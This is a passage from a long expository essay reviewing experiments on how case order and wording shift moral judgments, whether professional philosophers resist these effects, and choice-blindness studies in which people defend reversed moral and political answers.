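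The researchers devised a case called PosPush to separate this theory from its rivals. A train is about to hit three people, whose bodies would stop it before it reached a fourth person further along the track. The agent can push the three out of the way, but the train will then kill the fourth. The rescue comes first and leads to the death, so a reader cannot isolate the killing from the rescue. Participants approved of PosPush about as much as Switch, so its rating had room to fall. But among 138 people, it scored 4.27 when it came first and 4.34 after Push. A lingering negative emotion from Push should have lowered the rating, and so should a wish for consistency, unless people thought that pushing someone out of danger was too different from pushing someone into it to call for the same answer.

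PosPush also seemed to raise approval of Switch, from 4.28 to 4.69, in an experiment with 135 people. The theory predicts this, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.07, or half that in a one-sided test for a rise).

The asymmetry also appears outside trolley cases. In another experiment, 532 people judged pairs of cases about a fire, a shark attack and a gas leak in a hospital. In one version of the shark story, a bystander makes a noise that sends the shark towards another swimmer. In the other, he shoots a man on the pier, who falls into the water and distracts the shark. Cases with separable outcomes, like the first version, scored 3.87 when they came first and 3.33 when they followed a case in which the death was a means. Cases in which the death was a means scored 2.60 when they came first and 2.69 when they came second. The effect on the separable cases was smaller than in the trolley experiments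 (d of about 0.38), but it appeared even when the two cases came from different stories. An order effect therefore doesn't require close resemblance between cases, though resemblance may strengthen it, as the five-case experiment suggested.

In their last experiment, Wiegmann and Waldmann asked people to rate each act on a scale from a clear case of killing (1) to a clear case of saving (6). Switch scored 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after Push, while the scores for Push and PosPush did not change. This agrees with what the Italian students said about intentional killing. However, it doesn't establish whether people condemn Switch because they see it as a killing, or condemn it first and then describe it to match.

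### Order effects in legal cases

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) provides the most recent substantial evidence, from five studies in which 1,023 people, mostly without legal training, decided pairs of life-or-death cases. In the first study, 199 British participants played a judge deciding whether a patient could lawfully kill himself on hospital premises so that his organs could save two others. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. In small pretests, most people approved of the request in the multiple sclerosis case, and most opposed it in the depression case.

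Across the studies, order again changed the verdict on one case in a pair and left the other stable. But the changeable verdict sometimes moved away from the verdict on the earlier case, which a wish for consistency cannot explain. Salience can, because the first case may draw attention to something the second lacks. The researchers then tried to make the relevant information salient without relying on the order of the cases, but this did not produce the same effect. Neither explanation therefore accounts for all their results.

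Order may also matter within a single case. Belian, Geipel and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Language Modality on Order Effects In Jury Punishment Judgements*, describe a planned experiment that varies whether jurors learn about extenuating background before or after they learn about the offence. They predict that information given first will have more influence when people hear the case than when they read it.

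### Did people learn something from the first case?

When an earlier case makes a consideration salient, the change in verdict may reflect learning rather than distortion. The philosopher Alastair Norcross reports that most of his students permit diverting the trolley when he asks about Switch first, but considerably fewer do after he has described killing a healthy person for his organs. A student who had thought only about how many lives are saved may realise that other things matter too, and she might well endorse that as a reason to reconsider Switch. Learning would also explain the asymmetry, because the benefit of saving more lives is already obvious in Push, so people would learn nothing comparable from seeing Switch first.

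Lombrozo's 112 participants read both Switch and Push before judging either, but the order in which they judged the cases still made a difference of 0.79 points. The effect therefore can't be explained simply by one group lacking facts that the other had. Participants may still have learned something by judging, since those who judged Switch first may not have thought hard about the man on the footbridge until they had to answer.

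It is also unclear what lesson people would be learning. If they learn from Push that they may not use someone's death as a means, that gives them no reason to condemn Switch, where the death is a side effect. If they learn never to cause an innocent person's death to save others, they should have judged PosPush more harshly too. A narrower lesson about causing a death directly could fit both results, because the death in PosPush is more indirect. But the Italian students showed no sign of having learned a general lesson about killing. When Lanteri and colleagues asked whether intentionally killing someone differs morally from letting someone die, 74 percent of each order group said yes.

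Lombrozo's study offers some support for the view that reasoning plays a part. She also asked all 336 participants, including those who saw only one trolley case, about lying, torture and other acts, and classed them by how far they thought good consequences could justify such acts. Only those who leaned towards judging acts by their consequences rated Switch and Push closer together when they saw both. This makes sense, since the two acts have the same consequences. But that principle favours acting in both cases, so applying it should have raised the rating of Push and left that of Switch unchanged. Instead, both ratings moved towards the middle. Comparing the cases seems to have made these people more consistent, but the fall in Switch's rating went against the principle that would justify the consistency.

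The legal studies also count against the learning explanation. If a first case works by teaching people a relevant point, then pointing it out directly should work too, but in those studies it did not. Learning probably explains some changes of mind, especially in a classroom where students discuss the cases, but the experiments give little reason to think it explains most of the drop in Switch.

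A more direct test would be to ask everyone to judge Switch again at the end. If people had learned something from Push, those who began with Switch should lower their original rating, and the two groups' ratings should converge. Any remaining gap would have to come from something other than learning. Wiegmann and colleagues' program locked each answer once it was given, so participants could not revise their ratings.

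## Are professional philosophers less affected?

Moral philosophers have compared Switch with Push many times, so they should learn little from judging one before the other. If order effects came mainly from people noticing a consideration for the first time, the effects should be weak in philosophers. Philosophers are also the closest real counterparts to the informed, reflective people whose conclusions an extrapolating system would try to predict. Several research teams have therefore tested them and usually found them about as easy to influence as other people.

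### The expertise defence

Much moral philosophy relies on intuitions, meaning verdicts on cases that people reach without inferring them from a principle. When psychologists showed that lay people's intuitions depend on wording and order, some philosophers replied that trained philosophers' intuitions are steadier. This reply is called the expertise defence. As Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, its supporters often compare philosophy with mathematics and physics, where lay people's mistakes cast no doubt on the experts. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that for the defence to work, philosophers' intuitions must differ from lay people's and be less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors.

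Kauppinen suggests in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that the skill might involve picking out the features of a case that are meant to matter, ignoring the rest, and using finer categories for the verdict. An untrained reader may feel torn about Switch because the man on the sidetrack has a right not to be killed. A trained philosopher can distinguish violating a right from permissibly infringing it, and may decide that diverting the boxcar only infringes it.

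The main reason to doubt that professional philosophers are less affected is that they lack feedback on their moral judgments. A chess player who misjudges a position soon finds out, but nothing shows a philosopher that they have misjudged a trolley case. The philosopher Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues argued in 2010 that people cannot refine their intuitions without clear feedback.

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, and the vast majority said that philosophical training contributes to moral expertise. They widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems, but fewer agreed that philosophers are better at judging them.

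### The 2012 study

Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and with people outside academia. All three groups judged trolley cases, pairs about moral luck (such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl), and pairs about acts and omissions (such as snatching a drowning person's life vest and failing to offer one).

Among philosophers, 54 percent gave Switch and Push the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 73 percent when Push came first. This gap of 19 percentage points was slightly larger than the gaps among non-academics (15 points) and other academics (16 points). For philosophers with a doctorate and a specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 50 and 75 percent. Averaged over all three kinds of case, order affected philosophers' judgments no less than those of the other two groups.

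The researchers also asked whether using one person's death as a means to save several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing the death as a side effect. They counted "worse" as endorsing the Doctrine of Double Effect. Among philosophers, 62 percent of those who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46 percent of those who had seen Push first (p = 0.02), although all of them had judged both cases by then. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, suggests that order influenced whether philosophers distinguished the two cases, and that some then chose a principle to match. On this view, philosophers use their skill mainly to rationalise verdicts that have the same causes as everyone else's.

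The gap was larger when the order of the moral luck cases also encouraged or discouraged drawing distinctions. Seventy percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when both pairs were arranged to encourage distinctions, compared with 28 percent when both were arranged to discourage them. Among ethicists with doctorates, the figures were 62 and 29 percent. But moral luck has no obvious bearing on the Doctrine of Double Effect, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman later listed this effect among those they had not predicted. Unpredicted effects are more likely to be chance findings, so the 42-point gap is weaker evidence than it would be if they had predicted it.

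Jeremy Pierce, replying to Schwitzgebel's post, objected that fitting a principle to one's verdicts is a proper method in ethics, not a fallacy. Reflective equilibrium does include this step. Schwitzgebel answered that one can reach a true principle this way and even defend it soundly, but he was troubled that philosophers' endorsements depended on something they would not accept as a reason. This seems right, and it means that any fault lies in the starting judgments.

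### The 2015 study

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study gave philosophers a better chance to resist order and framing effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94 percent of whom had doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, and then two disease-type problems, one with "saved" wording and one with "die" wording.

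On the seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean morally worse, Switch scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (d = 0.62). The average crossed the midpoint, from mildly good to mildly bad. Push scored 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 after Switch, and Drop went from 4.8 to 4.3. Both decreases were statistically significant, so with enough participants, a small order effect is detectable even for Push.

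The table shows how many people gave both of their trolley cases the same rating. The researchers left out the 2 percent who rated Switch worse than the other case.

| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| 2012: academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| 2012: philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| 2015: everyone who judged Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
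| 2015: everyone who judged Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| 2015: philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| 2015: other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The ethics specialists had the largest gap, 30 points, but there were only 99 of them, and the true gap could plausibly be from about 12 to 48 points. The difference between them and the other philosophers was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and it was one of many comparisons. We can't conclude that specialising in ethics makes people easier to influence, but the result doesn't support the idea that specialists are less easily influenced either.

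The 2015 order results for philosophers as a whole are less damning than Schwitzgebel and Cushman make them sound. By rough estimates from the published percentages, about 39 percent of philosophers gave the cases the same rating when Switch came first and 53 percent when it came second. For other academics, the figures were about 33 and 60 percent, so the philosophers' gap was about half as large. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and in 2012 the order effect was slightly larger among philosophers. Together, the studies give little reason to expect a consistent advantage for philosophers, but they don't rule out a modest one. The 2015 test was sensitive enough to detect an order effect less than half as strong in philosophers as in other academics, measured by odds ratios, but it could easily have missed a smaller difference.

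The wording result gives less reason to think philosophers have an advantage. In the first disease-type problem they saw, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble in the "die" wording and 32 percent in the "saved" wording, compared with 83 and 43 percent of the other academics. Converted as before, the philosophers' gap is a d of about 1.1, close to Tversky and Kahneman's original result and about twice the average that McDonald and colleagues found.

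On the second problem, which had the opposite wording, the usual gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The reported odds ratios imply that about 61 percent of all participants chose the gamble when the "die" wording came second, and about 59 percent when the "saved" wording did. The wording still affected people's answers. The share choosing the gamble rose from about 39 to 61 percent among those who began with "saved" and fell from about 82 to 59 percent among those who began with "die", but their earlier answers apparently limited the shift.

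Schwitzgebel and Cushman use this pattern to argue against Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If that were why the answers differed, the same words should have produced the same gap in the second problem. They also expected experts to know that the numbers were meant to be exact. Both points are reasonable, but a wish to give consistent answers could hide the effect of an "at least" reading in the second problem.

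### Reflection, familiarity and stable opinions

The researchers asked half of the participants to reflect before answering. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds with the case on the screen, and the researchers told them to think of arguments on both sides and of how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. Participants who knew the trolley literature could probably guess what would come next.

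The instructions to reflect had some effect. The median time spent on the first trolley case doubled from 49 to 98 seconds, and 39 percent of the reflecting participants gave their two trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54 percent of the others. But reflection did not detectably weaken the influence of order or wording. By Kauppinen's reading of the results, about 23 percent of the reflecting philosophers rated the cases as equally bad when Switch came first, and 39 percent when it came second. A minute and a half is very little time compared with the months a philosopher may spend on a paper, so the result is evidence against a quick remedy but shows little about the effects of long reflection.

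Knowing the subject did not detectably help either. Of the philosophers, 77 percent said they were familiar with trolley problems and the Doctrine of Double Effect, 20 percent claimed expertise on them, and 40 percent said they had held a stable opinion about them before the study. For framing effects, the figures were 62, 13 and 26 percent. Philosophers in each of these groups seemed as easy to influence as other philosophers, and if anything slightly easier. These comparisons involve fewer people, so they could reliably detect only large differences. Still, the philosophers who said they had a stable opinion did show an order effect, so having one did not fully protect them.

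Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit this surprised them. They still doubt that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson would rate Push and Switch as equally bad in one order but not the other. They may be right about Thomson, but they have not found a measure of expertise that identifies such people.

Other evidence makes this result less surprising. Reyna and colleagues found in 2014 that intelligence analysts were more prone to the framing effect in the disease problem than college students. Philosophers perform unusually well on a short test of maths problems with tempting wrong answers, so they have some skill at overruling a first reaction. But people can find their mistakes in those problems by checking the arithmetic, which they can't do in the disease problem.

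### The effect on principles did not replicate

The most striking result of 2012, that order changed which principle philosophers endorsed, did not replicate in 2015. Among philosophers, 59 percent of those who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62 percent of those who saw Push or Drop first. This small difference is in the opposite direction from the 2012 effect, and the confidence interval excludes an effect as large as the original 16 points. Other academics endorsed the doctrine more often when they saw Push or Drop first (58 percent) than when they saw Switch first (51 percent), which Schwitzgebel and Cushman cannot explain.

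Unlike the 2012 study, the 2015 study put the disease-type problems between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, left out the other kinds of case, and instructed half of the participants to reflect. It also did not repeat the arrangement that produced the 70 and 28 percent. Only 66 philosophers were in the condition closest to the original and had not heard of the earlier research. Among them, 55 percent endorsed the doctrine in one order and 54 percent in the other, but with so few people the result is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The 2012 result could depend on conditions that were missing in 2015, or it could have been a fluke. Until someone replicates it, it is poor evidence that order alone can change a philosopher's principles.

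In 2015, the principles philosophers endorsed also depended on which cases they had judged, an effect separate from that of order. Those who had judged Push were less likely than those who had judged Drop to say that harming someone face to face is better than harming them less directly (22 against 32 percent), and more likely to say it is worse (16 against 10 percent). This effect could be legitimate, since Push gives a vivid example of harm by bodily contact and Drop doesn't. But most of the philosophers presumably knew of such examples already, and a single reminder should not change a settled principle.

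Among non-philosophers, 60 percent of those who saw Push endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect, compared with 50 percent of those who saw Drop. That difference is harder to justify, because the doctrine treats Push and Drop alike. Philosophers' figures differed in the same direction (63 and 57 percent), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

### Other effects tested on philosophers

Tobia and colleagues tested whether philosophers' moral judgments change when the person acting is "you" rather than someone else. They gave 62 philosophers at a conference a case by Bernard Williams, in which a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but will free the other nineteen if a visitor shoots one of them. When the visitor was "you", 36 percent of the philosophers said there was an obligation to shoot, but only 9 percent said so when the visitor was "Jim". Forty undergraduates showed the reverse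 pattern, with 19 percent for "you" and 53 percent for "Jim". A second experiment asked 49 philosophers whether it was permissible to divert the trolley in Switch. When the person acting was "you", 89 percent said yes, compared with 64 percent when it was "John". This was again the reverse of the pattern among undergraduates.

Demaree-Cotton's objection, that people know more about themselves than about a stranger, applies to philosophers too. Tobia and colleagues reply that it would help philosophers only if they believed, correctly, that they had, say, better motives than Jim. But the results are doubtful and add little to the case against philosophers. The samples were small, and a larger study later found no such effect in philosophers or lay people. Tobia, Chapman and Stich also reported that a clean smell changes philosophers' moral judgments, but this adds little either, because research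 on such subtle features of people's surroundings has, as Knobe notes, often failed to replicate.

The larger study is by Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, who in 2021 described a preregistered experiment on moral philosophers and lay people. Each participant judged five cases, and the researchers worded all five either to raise or to lower agreement. The cases tested these effects:

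- Focus: describing the result of an act as saving five swimmers or as killing a fisherman.
- Prospect: the "saved" and "die" wordings of the disease problem.
- Accounting: changing how people mentally group costs and benefits.
- Perspective: making the agent "you" or someone else.
- Decoy: adding an option that makes another look better by comparison.

Across all five together, the wording influenced both groups. The effect was larger in lay people, but the difference was not significant. Individually, only Prospect clearly affected the philosophers, while both Prospect and Focus clearly affected lay people. On a more lenient test, Accounting and Decoy also influenced both groups, but Perspective influenced neither.

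Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers have an advantage in some cases, most notably Focus. They may be right, but a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not by themselves show that the groups differ. Schwitzgebel asked about this and learned that the Focus result would not remain significant after a correction for testing several effects at once, although the Prospect result would. One of the researchers said he would still bet on Focus replicating. Even if it does, Horvath and Wiegmann think it would do little to support the expertise defence, because nobody could have predicted which effects philosophers would resist without testing them.

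An experiment by Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer, *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, is more troubling because it changed the verdict on Push, which had seemed fairly stable. The philosopher Peter Unger had argued that people would accept pushing the man if the case offered more options. In the researchers' version, a train threatens nine people, and the agent can push one person, drop two through a trap door, redirect another train so that it kills four, or choose another option. According to Kauppinen, 32 percent of ethicists accepted pushing in the ordinary case when they saw it first, compared with 55 percent of those who had first seen the case with six options. The extra options were not available in the ordinary case, but having seen them may have made killing one person look like the least bad choice. Lay people were no more susceptible than the ethicists.

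Philosophical training changes some verdicts. Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel followed philosophy undergraduates in Warsaw for three and a half years and compared them with cognitive science students, as Daily Nous reported in *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* After an ethics course, the philosophy students' verdicts changed on two standard cases, one about a violinist who needs another person's body to survive and one about responsibility, but not on a third, about a machine that provides pleasant experiences. Overall, the researchers found no persuasive evidence that students improved at judging cases they had not discussed in class. They suspect that students mostly adopt the standard verdicts they learn. The study followed undergraduates rather than professionals, and the comparison group had also studied some philosophy. But if the researchers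 are right, philosophers may agree about a case partly because they were taught the same verdict.

### Do these experiments test the right skill?

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. A philosopher might have reactions to Push and Switch that are as unstable as anyone else's but know not to base a theory on them. Rawls's considered judgments already exclude verdicts that people give hesitantly, so evidence that some first reactions are unstable does not show that philosophers rely on them.

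Rini also finds the results puzzling. A philosopher who has taught Switch for years could repeat her usual answer, and then order would have no effect even if her original answer had been badly biased. Rini considers four possible reasons why this didn't happen. Some participants may not have been experts, some may have answered carelessly, and some may never have formed a view but had to pick an answer. In a survey of philosophers that allowed other responses, only 47.9 percent simply accepted either switching or not switching. Fourth, philosophers may have had a view but been unable to reproduce it. Rini thinks only this last possibility could threaten the expertise defence, and only if the philosophers were unaware of their instability. In a 2010 study by Jennifer Cole Wright, order had less influence on lay people's judgments when they were confident, so people may have some sense of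 which verdicts to trust.

Rini wrote mainly about the 2012 study, and the 2015 study counters part of her case. Lack of familiarity can't explain order effects in philosophers who knew the cases, and carelessness is a less likely explanation for those who spent twice as long on them. The philosophers who claimed a stable opinion come close to the group she says would pose a real threat. But they answered only one general question about stability, after the experiment, and did not say how confident they were in each verdict. Also, someone who always thinks switching is permissible could still rate it 3 one day and 4 the next. Kauppinen makes a similar complaint about the scale, since philosophers mostly debate whether acts are permissible, not how bad they are. The complaint does not apply to the disease problem, where people chose a program, or to the study with six options, where they judged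 whether pushing was acceptable.

Rini also stresses that only a minority of philosophers changed their view of the doctrine in the 2012 study, about 42 percent overall and 34 percent of the ethicists. She infers these figures from differences between groups, so they are minimums. She accepts that philosophers can't tell by introspection whether they belong to this minority.

Kauppinen mainly objects that an online questionnaire removes the conditions in which philosophers exercise their skill. Thomson presented Switch to test the claim that one may never do harm even to prevent greater harm, and her readers can consider the case with that claim and other cases in mind. Philosophers also discuss their verdicts with critics and revise them. This describes their work fairly, but it makes the expertise defence hard to test. Kauppinen himself doubts that expertise with cases can be tested except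 by using one's own judgment to assess other people's. He also grants Rini's point that philosophers who consider a case in the context of a theory are often the most biased, because they already favour one side.

The experiments are not evidence against other kinds of expertise. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, argues that philosophers help people make informed choices by setting out the theoretical costs and benefits of different positions, even if people weigh these differently. Philosophers can do this well even if their intuitions about trolley cases are no more stable than other people's.

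In 2008 the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggested that moral philosophers might accept diverting the trolley in Loop only because Thomson introduced it alongside Switch. When he showed undergraduates a footbridge case first and then a variant of Loop, most of those who gave an opinion thought it impermissible to kill the one person in either case. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusion. This is mildly reassuring, but authors usually choose the order after making up their minds, so it is a poor guide to the order in which they first met the cases.

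Rini proposes asking the same philosophers about the same cases at two different times. They would state their confidence in each verdict and could answer that they had no settled view. If even their confident verdicts changed, that would seriously weaken the expertise defence.

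## Do people really defend moral positions they never took?

Rini's proposed test measures whether people give the same verdict twice. Choice-blindness experiments measure whether people recognise an answer they gave a few minutes ago, which sounds easier. In the best-known moral version, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and about half argued for the opposite of what they had marked. Researchers now disagree about how many of these participants truly failed to notice the reversal.

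Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) first used the method with faces, in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants detected 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26 percent counting those they claimed afterwards to have noticed.

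Some explanations clearly matched the swapped face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman cited the dark hair of the woman in the photograph they were given. Others matched the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had picked her because she smiled. On the whole, independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces people had actually chosen.

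A stranger's face is easy to forget, and little depends on the choice. People might be expected to know their moral views better.

### The survey that reverses itself

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg recruited 160 people walking through a park in Sweden. About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated moral issues the Swedish media were debating at the time. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree").

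The two-page survey was on a clipboard. A lightly glued slip on the first page showed some of the statements and covered reversed versions of them. When participants folded this page behind the clipboard to reach the second, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. When they turned back, they saw their own ratings beside the reversed statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale now appeared to have strongly agreed that the government should be permitted to do so.

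The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which were from manipulated trials. To prevent misreadings, the experimenter also restated each position as a question, such as "so you do agree that...?" The researchers left out 49 of the 320 manipulated trials, either because the trick had failed or because the participant had chosen the midpoint, where a reversal makes no difference.

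Participants corrected just under half of the remaining reversals. They caught about four in ten at the time, usually saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. They claimed to have noticed only a few more when the experimenter questioned them afterwards. The 69 percent who accepted at least one reversal include people who caught the other.

Many of the accepted reversals involved answers that were more than lukewarm. The average rating was 2.8 for people who had disagreed with the original statement and 7.2 for those who had agreed, so the typical reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points. People caught more reversals when their ratings were more extreme, but they still missed 31 percent of the reversals of answers at 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. The link with extreme ratings is hard to interpret because reversing a 9 changes the answer more than reversing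 a 6 does. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that people might have caught these reversals because the change was larger, not because their views were firmer.

People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at catching reversals. Political activity seemed to help only with current issues. Among politically active people, those who rated current issues caught more reversals at the time than those who rated general principles.

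A participant could accept a reversed answer but drift back to her real view while explaining it. To check for this, the researchers removed every mention of the rating from the transcripts and asked three raters to judge where on the scale each speaker stood. For accepted reversals, these estimates correlated with the altered rating at r = 0.71, while for unaltered answers they correlated with the real rating at r = 0.59. The explanations therefore matched false answers at least as well as true ones. Counting only cases where all three raters agreed, 53 percent of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

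Some of the reversed statements did not strictly contradict the originals. One statement called it morally deplorable to harbour immigrants whom the government had scheduled for deportation, and the reversed version called it morally commendable. Someone who thinks harbouring them is allowed but not praiseworthy can disagree with both, so she would have nothing to correct. Likewise, someone who ranks personal integrity and welfare equally can disagree that either is more important than the other. But this can't explain why people argued for the opposite view, and it hardly applies to the surveillance statement, since "forbidden" and "permitted" leave no middle ground. Hall and colleagues also found no difference in correction rates between individual statements, although with only about 34 usable reversals per statement, they could have missed a moderate difference.

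### Politics and religion

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried a more ambitious version shortly before Sweden's 2010 election. Participants marked how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 policies on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions disagreed. While 113 of them completed the form, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers favouring the other side, then stuck it over the original. Another 47 kept their own answers.

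Participants explained an average of four altered answers each and corrected 22 percent of them. The experimenter then added up the answers to show which coalition they favoured. In the manipulated group, 92 percent of people accepted a total that favoured the wrong coalition. Their voting intentions also moved towards that coalition by an average of 16 millimetres on a 100-millimetre line, compared with 2 millimetres in the control group.

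The researchers concluded that 48 percent of the manipulated group were willing to consider changing coalition, and contrasted this with polls showing about 10 percent of voters undecided. But the 48 percent includes 12 percent who were undecided throughout and 6 percent who began undecided and then chose a side. Only 10 percent of the group switched coalitions, and another 19 percent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. The manipulation therefore moved about 29 percent of the group away from a coalition they had supported, which is still remarkable for a conversation of a few minutes.

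The voting result did not replicate in Argentina. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), trained magicians interviewed 56 people in Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential election. Participants detected 40 percent of the altered answers, but nobody who had named a candidate changed their voting intention. Some said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, and others said the questions had not covered what they cared about.

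The researchers also ran an online version, which 3,106 people completed. When the website offered people the chance to change their answers, they left 55 percent of the altered ones alone. Voting intentions changed for 5 percent of the manipulated group and 3.9 percent of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People in both countries failed to correct altered answers, but a shift in voting intentions appeared in only one. One possible reason is that Argentine voters were already deeply divided over the outgoing government.

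Online participants were also less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they let the altered answers stand. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, but the position of the altered answers may explain part of it. The website always placed them just across the midpoint, at 40 or 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and people may feel less sure about any answer so close to the middle.

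In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) extended the method to religion. Across three studies, a substantial share of participants endorsed and justified reversals of their stated beliefs on questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to detect the changes. The reversals also moved participants' later self-reported attitudes by more than one standard deviation.

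### Do people notice and keep quiet?

All these results depend on what participants say. Someone who notices a swap may play along without mentioning it, in which case she is not confabulating.

Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy in the moral survey. They told participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions, and participants could always say they had misread the form. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions and finally showed people how the trick worked. They argue that anyone embarrassed about defending the wrong side had a motive to claim they had noticed, yet few did. Johansson made a similar point about the faces, telling the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants were afraid to say something odd was going on.

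*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), from the University of Tübingen, presents the strongest challenge to this view. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer and asked which photograph in each pair had scored higher for beauty. On eight of the 30 trials, the screen then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds, and participants had to explain why they had chosen it. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the manipulation and asked everyone to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

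Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time but identified 84 percent afterwards, including 83 percent of those they had not reported. Guessing can't explain this, because they wrongly picked only about 3 percent of the pairs that had not been swapped.

Ten of the 41 participants reported no swaps during the experiment, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for them. Many of those who reported only some of the swaps said they had thought they pressed the wrong key.

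The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise or mental effort. Pupils widened more at swapped pictures than at correct ones, whether or not the person reported the swap. This evidence is less important than the memory test because it doesn't prove awareness on its own. An earlier pupil study found much the same and attributed it to effort, and a brain can register a mismatch without the person ever becoming aware of it.

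A second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, like those in the 2005 study, and gave a less clear result. The 23 participants reported 60 percent of the swaps at the time but identified only 43 percent afterwards, including 29 percent of those they had not reported. They also failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had reported, so the test missed many that people had noticed. If people remembered the swaps they noticed but did not report as well as the ones they reported, and wrongly picked unnoticed swaps as rarely as ordinary pairs, then they had noticed nearly half of the unreported swaps. This rough estimate suggests that people often noticed a swap without reporting it, and also often failed to notice one.

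| Experiment | Swaps reported at the time | Swaps reported then or claimed later |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2005 | 13% | at most 26% |
| Moral survey, 2012 | about 40% | just under 50% |
| Tübingen, colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
| Tübingen, faces | 60% | 72% |

The Tübingen results do not transfer directly to moral views. The participants were choosing between pictures, and half of the pictures they had to explain were wrong. Someone who thinks the first swap was her own mistake can easily become suspicious by the fifth, and reports did become more frequent as the swaps accumulated. It is also easier to guess that the swaps are part of the experiment after eight of them than after the two in the moral survey. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have missed a swap at first and worked it out from memory once they knew about the manipulation. They also accept that people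 may have different reasons for keeping quiet when a magic trick alters a paper form, but they see no reason why silent detection should occur only on computers.

Participants' later reports differed sharply between the experiments. In the first Tübingen experiment, 30 of the 41 people mentioned the swaps before the researchers revealed them, and everyone claimed to have noticed afterwards. After the moral survey, people claimed to have noticed only a few more reversals, even when the experimenter showed them the glued slip. If silent detection had been as common in the survey, more people should have said at that point that they had noticed.

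But the Swedish researchers asked people to point out the altered statements only if they first said something had felt wrong. Anyone who noticed but preferred not to admit it would not have taken the test that was so revealing in Tübingen. Future moral surveys could easily improve on this by asking every participant to pick out the altered statements. Until one does, 69 percent is best treated as an upper limit on the share of people who truly missed a reversal. The true figure could be well below that, but the Tübingen data give little reason to think it is close to zero.

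### Trust in the experimenter

Failing to notice a switched answer and failing to mention it may have the same cause. People expect experimenters to hand back the answer they gave, so when the answer on the page differs from the one they remember, they may doubt their memory. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* by making the experimenter look unreliable.

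In the first experiment, 77 students in Chile chose between faces on a computer and explained each choice by clicking a button. One button said they had chosen the other face. The computer swapped the faces on trials 7, 10 and 14. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error stopped the program after trial 8, and an actor posing as a researcher came to fix it. He acted confident and capable with one group and admitted to the other that he lacked the skills.

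| Group | Trial 7 (before the error) | Trial 10 | Trial 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent researcher | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| Incompetent researcher | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| No error | 13% | 13% | 29% |

The percentages show how many people reported each swap. The detection rate quadrupled right after the incompetent performance, but by the last swap the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Each group had only about 25 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two more experiments varied people's expectations before the task began, one through a conversation in the waiting room and the other through an online study's welcome message. Across the three experiments, people reported more swaps when the researchers seemed less reliable.

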